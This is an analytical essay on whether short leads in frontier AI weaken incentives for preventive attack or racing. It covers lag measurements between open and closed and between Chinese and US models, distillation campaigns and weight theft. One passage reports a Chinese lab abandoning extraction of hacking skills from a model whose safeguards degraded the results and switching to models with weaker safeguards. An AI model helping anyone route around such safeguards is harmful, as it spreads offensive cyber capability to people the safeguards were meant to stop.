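# Short Leads, Fast Diffusion and the Incentive to Strike or Sprint in the AI Race

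## What are first-mover incentives, and why would short leads weaken them?

A first-mover incentive is a reason to act before a rival does, in order to gain something that the second to act cannot have. Companies face such incentives in new markets, and states in crises and arms races. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin applied the idea to artificial intelligence, saying that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world". Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, opened with that remark and asked whether it was likely to be true. Many officials have since spoken as if it were. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", meaning a race against China.

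If being first is worth that much, a state has two tempting options. It can attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeds, by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing data centres. Or it can sprint, which means developing its own AI as fast as possible to get there first, spending more and accepting more risk, including thinner safety testing. Both are dangerous, because an attack on a nuclear-armed country could end in nuclear war and a sprint could produce a system that nobody controls. Neither makes much sense unless the advantage of being first is very large, and some analysts doubt that it is. They argue that rivals catch up within a few months, and that so short a lead hardly justifies a war or a gamble with the state's own safety.

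### The terms of the debate

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, including unreleased ones. A lead is the time between the leader gaining an ability and the follower matching it. If a Chinese laboratory can first do in June what an American one could first do in January, the American lead is five months.

People often confuse the lead with the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the leader and the follower at one moment. If the leader improves by one step a month and the follower trails by six months, the gap is six steps. If both then improve at three steps a month, the follower still trails by six months, but the gap grows to eighteen steps. Catch-up time is a third measure, of how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped.

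Diffusion is the spread of capability from the leader to everyone else. It happens through theft, published ideas and staff who change employers. It also happens through open weights, where a developer releases a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and through distillation, where a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly its usual meaning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stronger definition, AI as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The claim that AGI brings dominance is easier to believe under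 the stronger definition.

A first-mover advantage is whatever an actor gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, for however long the gain lasts. The concept has a long history in business research, and the findings there should make anyone cautious. The management scholar Marvin Lieberman, in the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, lists four market conditions and holds that a pioneer cannot keep its advantage without at least one of them:

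- technology that the pioneer can keep to itself;
- scarce resources that it can seize early;
- costs to customers of switching supplier;
- network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

Patents and secrecy can protect a technology, but Lieberman notes that this is hard where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog. Seizing resources early seldom gives a large advantage. Pioneers also pay for the experiments and mistakes. A fast follower, which lets others bear those costs and then copies quickly, often does better.

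Frontier AI fits this picture of a fragile advantage fairly well, although chips may be a rare example of a resource worth seizing early. Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that advanced AI could help the rich get richer if only the richest companies and countries could afford the computing power needed for the best algorithms.

States worry about more than market share. The largest proposed first-mover advantage is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority in technology and other means great enough to permit "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a single step forward would bring it. They argue that very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country with today's systems but be of little use against a rival one step behind. In their example, a decisive advantage might require the leader to be at capability level 30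 while everyone else is at level 15. On this view, the advantage depends on the size of the capability gap, so a short lead prevents it only while progress is slow enough to keep the gap small.

The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as action to stop an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, and a pre-emptive strike as a response to an obvious threat of attack. Bombing a data centre because of what a rival might do with next year's model would be preventive. Writers on AI do not always follow this usage, and in economic models of races "preemption" means deploying early so that a rival cannot deploy first, rather than attacking. The state that is ahead might also attack. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

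### The argument from short leads

Horowitz gave an early version of the argument. Commercial firms drive most AI research, so if military uses resemble civilian ones, advances will reach armed forces around the world quickly and first-mover advantages will be hard to maintain. If military AI came mainly from defence laboratories instead, Horowitz expected it to be harder to copy and the early adopter's advantage to be larger. The argument was about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, not AGI.

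In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the case more bluntly, and for today's systems. They write that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none. Instead, there is a continuing competition with "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead". Their reasoning, in steps, is as follows.

1. Leads at the frontier last months. The Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts earlier technologies, where a rival needed years or decades to replicate a discovery, with AI, where it needs months or even weeks. Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which appeared in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. One pair of models proves little, so the test here is measurement: how far behind the followers are across many models and many kinds of task, unreleased systems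 included.

2. Capabilities spread to rivals whether or not the leader wants them to. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release itself showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and they redirected their efforts towards it. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies leak slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft, and in the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that nobody can download. Testing this premise means asking which channels carry frontier AI to rivals, and how much of a lead each of them closes.

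3. A state can do little of lasting consequence with a lead of that length. Arbel and Tokson argue that a temporary military edge becomes a permanent victory only if the leader conquers its rival, destroys its ability ever to do AI research, or frightens it into permanent submission. This is the least secure step. They show that such a victory would be monstrous and would probably invite nuclear escalation, which is a different thing from showing that a state with much better AI could not bring it off. Everything turns on what armies, spies and economies could actually achieve in half a year.

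4. So the prize of being first rarely repays the cost of winning it. This conclusion needs checking twice, once for preventive attack and once for sprinting, because the costs differ so much.

All four steps also depend on a brief lead staying brief. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a leader might pull away within months, in what forecasters call a fast takeoff. Arbel and Tokson treat this as the one potential case for a durable lead, but they doubt it because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. A lead could also grow more slowly, through the economy. In a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Tobias Sytsma describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a leader deploys its AI, earns more, reinvests the earnings and keeps widening its lead. Either process would invalidate the conclusion, even if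 today's leads are short.

### The winner-takes-all view

*The Nuclear Fallacy*, published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, starts from the opposite belief. It describes a "massive first-mover advantage" and puts the winner's monopolist interval, the time during which only one side has the capability, at close to infinity. On this view, Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first.

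Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this idea formally. In a simplified version, let *q* be the chance that deploying AGI ends in a catastrophe in which everyone loses *D*. Let *V* be the prize for the first mover and *S* what is left for the second. A state that deploys first can expect (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, and a state that lets its rival deploy first can expect (1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*. The difference is (1 − *q*)(*V* − *S*), which does not depend on *D*. As long as *V* is bigger than *S*, going first beats going second, even when *D* is so large that both states would be better off if neither deployed. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe does not restrain the racers and only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.

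This result rests on two assumptions that a believer in short leads would reject. First, Tan assumes that the rival will deploy regardless and that the risk is the same whoever deploys, so holding back does not improve safety. Second, Tan sets *S* at roughly zero, which builds the winner-takes-all view into the model. If followers soon have nearly everything the leader has, *S* approaches *V* and the incentive to rush weakens. Tan's own remedies include "prize-sharing", in which the winner hands over part of the gains. Rapid diffusion would do something similar without an agreement.

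Other models vary how much being first is worth. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the winner's advantage range from 0, where winning brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. The smaller the advantage, the less harmful a loss of control over AI has to look before a mutual pause becomes stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that when companies have agreed to pace themselves, a firm is more tempted to break the agreement the longer it can build a lead before its rival can respond.

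Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the point with a table of payoffs. Initially, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They then cut the payoff when both race to 1, to reflect the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage may never arrive. A state whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing, but a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In this table, short leads weaken the temptation to race but not the fear of a racing rival. To address that fear, they need the further argument that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

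### An illustration with invented numbers

The disagreement is easier to see as a sum:

Value of being first = (monthly benefit × months of lead) + (chance that the lead becomes permanent × value of permanent dominance)

Suppose leading is worth 1 unit a month, a sprint would secure a six-month lead, and the sprint's downsides total 10 units, counting money spent, lost safety and angered rivals. If the lead has no chance of becoming permanent, being first is worth 6 units and the sprint is a net loss of 4. The lead would have to last more than ten months for the sprint to be worthwhile.

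If there is also a 5% chance that the lead becomes permanent, and permanent dominance is valued at 1,000, the total is 6 + 50 = 56 and the sprint is well worth it. It is worthwhile at any chance above 0.4%, or one in 250. Halving the lead to three months lowers the total only from 56 to 53, while halving the chance of permanence lowers it to 31.

For a state considering an attack, the same calculation gives the loss it hopes to avoid. But the harm from war would be far greater than 10. If it were 500, and the attack were certain to succeed, the chance of permanence would have to exceed 49% for attacking to make sense. Two governments could therefore agree on all these numbers and conclude that sprinting is worthwhile but bombing isn't.

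The two parts of the sum are partly linked, because a longer lead leaves more time for something permanent to happen. Nobody knows the chance of permanence, and a government will act on whatever figure it believes. Still, most of the disagreement is about that figure. Arbel and Tokson put it near zero, while the Lowy Institute's "near infinity" amounts to putting it near one.

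## How long are the leads in frontier AI?

When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, some analysts thought it could bring China within "weeks" of the United States, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) assessed the same model in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and estimated that Chinese companies would match the best American model eleven months after its launch. Arbel and Tokson's example of o1 and R1, released four months apart, falls between the two. Most of the disagreement comes from what people compare and how they convert test scores into dates.

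People use "the gap" for three different leads: that of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, over open ones; that of the United States over China; and that of one leading laboratory over the next, which is usually very small. The first two are easy to confuse because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. But Amazon has released an open American model, and Alibaba sells access to Chinese models whose weights it keeps private. The lead over the rival country matters most to a government considering an attack or a sprint. The lag of open models matters because anyone can download them.

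### Open models against closed ones

The simplest way to measure a lead uses only scores and release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on the Progress Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

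A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are therefore easier to compare. They include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, and show no obvious trend.

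The research group Epoch AI uses a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index is based on item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and benchmarks as exam questions, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. This means a model can be scored without taking every benchmark, and success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one. Using this index, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

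Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, reached a similar figure using a different method. It used data from METR, an evaluation group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do, and that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, they passed the open models' present level 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months ago. Mozilla also reports that open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would take the lead in under a year, so the 4.4-month figure applies only to the middle of 2026.

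The lag is often longer on particular skills. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the group's findings. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached half a year earlier.

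Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability directly, and the lead it finds depends on the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI ran Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

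Open models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, before the gap narrowed to AISI's range of four to seven months. That range has roughly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, released in October, matched Anthropic's, released in June, on three new and better-defended networks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates a gap of about five months between Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and an open model with similar ability. Anthropic sells closed models and stands to gain from alarm about open ones, but its figure falls within the range from AISI, a British government body.

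All these numbers share a weakness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that a benchmark is useful only for comparing models of its own era. Developers design a test to separate the models of the day, everyone improves on it until the scores bunch near the top, and people then lose interest in it. Following a single test over several years will make the followers appear to have caught up when the leaders have moved on to work that the test does not cover. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divided the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and ran a separate set of benchmarks for each. For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, trivia, general knowledge and short programming problems. They ran the open models on software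 and hardware from that time.

They found that the lead moves in cycles. A closed laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and narrow the gap. In each new era, open models took half as long to catch the first closed model as they had in the era before. That supports the argument from short leads, but the evidence covers only three eras. The cycle also means that a lag measured late in an era, when followers have copied the main advance, will be shorter than one measured just after the next advance.

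### Why the same model can be six weeks or six months behind

Indexes also express the capability gap in points, but dividing those points by the speed of progress can give a misleading estimate of the lag in months. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were eight points behind on average and that the lag was four months. In September 2026 it estimated that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month, since September 2024. At that speed, a gap of eight points would correspond to a lag of almost seven months.

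Reasonable methods can give different estimates of the same lead, partly because progress comes in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scored 150 in August, its successor scored 158 in April, and an open model scores 151 in May. The open model is one month behind if an analyst dates it by the next closed model above it, as Raschka does, but nine months behind if dated by the closed model just below it. Dividing the remaining seven-point gap by the long-run trend gives six months.

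A point is also not a fixed unit, because scores change as new test results come in. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared that autumn's seven-point gap to the gap between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 table, those two models are only 2.7 points apart. Dividing an old gap by a new rate of progress therefore mixes two scales.

The choice of index makes the largest difference of all. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag behind American models in four ways, with these results in months:

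| Index | Dated against the nearest American models | Read off fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 5.3 | 6.1 |

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. Epoch's index also covers very hard mathematics, where the model was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Epoch had tested the model on only a few benchmarks by then, so scaling01 had to estimate a provisional score. The higher figures still seem a better guide to general ability, because they rest on a wider range of tests and weight them by difficulty. In October 2026, the Artificial Analysis index ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Taken alone, that surprising result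 would mean that China had no lag behind OpenAI.

The eleven-month figure is a forecast, unlike the backward-looking lags above. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In July, scaling01 extended the trend line for Chinese models and found that it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach it in late December 2026.

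Both forecasts now look too slow. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, scored well above Claude Fable 5. scaling01 rates Claude Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview, which would make the real interval six and a half months. The comparison is rough because it combines two indexes, but it suggests that followers were moving faster than their own trend predicted.

### China against the United States

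The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has produced some of the longest estimates of the lead. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, on a par with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American systems that were only two months old.

CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, in which each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success rises with θ − δ. It gave equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). Developers could not easily have trained on two of the nine benchmarks. One of these, PortBench, is a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language. On a well-known public test of software repair, DeepSeek V4 scored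 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two competitors. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek chose which results to publish. But CAISI's equal weighting of five fields is a judgement, and another tester could defend a different one.

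Two months later the lag was shorter. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from June 2026 matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in cybersecurity. That makes about six months and four. Some of the scores behind those averages, in per cent, were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
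| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Public software-repair test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Private program-rewriting test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The Chinese model looks equal in mathematics and science but far behind in the last two rows. Tuning may explain some of this, since a developer can train towards a public test but not a private one. Saturation also explains some of it, because scores can't differ much when every model is above 90%. But ExploitBench is public and far from saturated, so neither explanation applies to it, and part of the unevenness must be real.

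Kimi K3 was just as uneven. The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking in the same month that its general scores caused alarm in Silicon Valley. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to build an exploit, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported overall exploit scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for leading American models. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that Kimi K3 may be behind because American companies block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trains on their models' answers learns little about hacking.

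For rivalry between states, when a company has a working model matters more than when it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before it released the weights. On Raschka's index, the launch came 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the shortest lag that any of these methods gives for a leading Chinese model in late 2026. The longest backward-looking estimate is CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek in the spring. Kyle Chan's statement to a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's top models lagged by "several months or more" was vague, but it has proved more accurate than claims that the lag was only weeks.

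### One leading laboratory against another

The leads are even shorter at the top. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four score between 155.3 and 156.6 in Epoch AI's table. The margin of error on each score is several points, so the index cannot show which model was best. Meta, which is also American, trailed this group. Its Muse Spark reached 155.1 on 8 April, two months after Opus 4.6 had passed that level.

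A mathematical discovery in October 2026 provides a check on estimates of the lead that does not depend on any index. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Computer scientists had built many other results on it. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation produced by its AI, according to The New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that it came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, was posted the same month and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

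Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same major result, apparently within days or weeks of each other. Anthropic's model had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it could not have learned it from OpenAI's paper. The exact lead is unclear, because OpenAI had its proof by 26 October at the latest but may have had it for some time before then. The order of publication therefore doesn't show who was first. A single problem is also a noisy measure of a lead, since a laboratory only finds what it sets its models to look for. Still, if either company had been a year ahead in mathematical reasoning, it would have been a remarkable coincidence for both to reach the result so close together.

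### What the lag figures leave out

The Claude model that found the algorithm was internal, so none of the indexes described above would have included it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. scaling01 notes from Anthropic's documentation that employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, although this may have been an earlier version. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected organisations, and the public had no model of similar ability until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Counting only publicly available models would therefore date that capability roughly three and a half months late.

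An error of that size is as large as some of the leads. Followers have unreleased models too, so part of the error cancels out, but probably not all of it. American companies spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the real lead. In mid-2026 they also had legal reasons to hold back their strongest systems. If a laboratory stopped releasing its best models, its measured lead would shrink to zero while its real lead grew. This case should most worry a government that estimates its rival's position from public benchmarks.

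Scores also leave out computing power. They measure what one copy of a model can do, but a country with more chips can run more copies at higher speed. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out almost six months later with a slightly lower score. However, a follower with a weaker but much cheaper model can afford many more attempts, which is an advantage at least on tasks where repeated attempts help. In AISI's trials, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

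Finally, the capability gap can be wide even when the lag is short. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cybersecurity, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the same level in February. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scored 57.2% on the exploit test, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

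## How do capabilities pass from the leader to its rivals?

A follower can stay close behind the leader by doing good research of its own or by copying from the leader, and its lag in months looks the same either way. Governments have reason to care about the difference because they can try to prevent copying but cannot stop a rival's scientists from having ideas. A rival may obtain a model's answers, the model itself, or the know-how used to build it, and what it must still develop on its own depends on which it gets.

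### Distillation

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions and a developer trains a "student" model on the answers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. Formally, training looks for the parameters that minimise

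−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token and p is the probability the student gives to that token. After enough examples, the student starts to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

A developer with full access to the teacher can train a student more effectively. Before writing each token, the teacher computes a probability for every token it might write, and a student learns more from all those probabilities than from the chosen token alone. Companies that sell access to closed models reveal few of these probabilities, and some also hide or summarise the model's reasoning, so rivals work mostly with finished text.

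In a small 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. The developer pays for an answer once and can then use it to train any number of models.

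Early attempts to imitate leading models copied their style better than their capabilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had picked up its confident manner without its knowledge and had barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

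Later results were much better, especially when the teacher's text included its reasoning. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a small Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy on about 800,000 examples made with R1, and that copy scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition. It trained another through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. That copy scored only 47%. However, DeepSeek added that advancing the frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

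Distillation works well for skills that a developer can cover with examples, such as competition mathematics, and less well for broad knowledge or reliability on unfamiliar work. This may be one reason GLM-5.2 matched American models on public mathematics tests but not on CAISI's private programming test.

A teacher model can also supply grades and practice tasks, as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to use the grades in reinforcement learning. Z.ai had Claude write practice tasks, solutions and tests, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*. A student model trained on grades can in principle become better than its teacher, because it does more than imitate the teacher's answers.

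#### How much of it goes on

Distillation is legal and common. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about rivals who distil a laboratory's models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

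In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic's later counts are much higher, including one for Alibaba reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* and others in the September report.

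| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

In two weeks DeepSeek had about eighty times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of this traffic came from DeepSeek's own customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests on to Claude and that DeepSeek kept the exchanges for training. These requests also exposed secrets to Anthropic, including surveillance data from a user it thought was probably linked to the Chinese army and working login details for a Russian government database.

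The counts measure how hard the companies tried, not how much they gained, because Anthropic can see what a company asked Claude but not how much the company's model improved as a result. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and has campaigned for the export controls that it says distillation undermines. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian has an interest too. Three months later, Anthropic reported that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and used them for distillation.

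#### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI took up the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. They also say DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

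Some of the advisory's details do not make sense. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, while R1 had come out in January. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, and the agencies may have meant those updates, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on.

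The agencies' main conclusion also goes further than their evidence. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. But a company might well put great effort into something that helps it only moderately, particularly if the alternative is expensive. The advisory is good evidence that distillation was widespread and deliberate, but much weaker evidence of how far behind the six companies would be without it.

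#### Speed and limits

Distillation can begin as soon as the teacher model is on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The three agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became available on 9 June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it in less than eight weeks.

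Rivals cannot distil a model until they have access to it, and the public waited more than three months for a model of similar ability to Mythos Preview. A laboratory can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it to itself, but then it cannot sell it.

Safeguards can also protect particular skills. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up because Fable's safeguards had degraded the results. Z.ai switched to another American laboratory's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, because its staff thought both had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 later led the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Z.ai's own work may explain part of this result, but the episode suggests that when several companies are at the frontier, a follower can learn from whichever has the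 weakest safeguards.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, expects the grey market in access to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. Universities and armies use the same technique as companies. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a second Reuters review, of more than 80 academic papers and patents, found Chinese military researchers training defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This fits Horowitz's expectation that commercial AI would reach armed forces quickly.

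### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, even if nobody outside the laboratory has used the model. The weights are a file of numbers. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the file takes up a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. To run the model, the thief needs suitable chips, software and a description of how the numbers fit together. The thief can then train the safeguards out of it, or use it to train another model, with access to all its output probabilities and no risk that the developer will close the thief's account.

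A rival that steals a model's weights cuts its lag behind the leader to almost zero that day, but the lag grows again unless the rival can improve the model or steal the next one. The weights contain no record of the training data, the failed experiments or the plans for the next version, and the people who know these things still work for the leader. The rival also needs its own chips to run the model. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it can run roughly a tenth as many copies, which matters if the value of advanced AI lies in having millions of copies at work.

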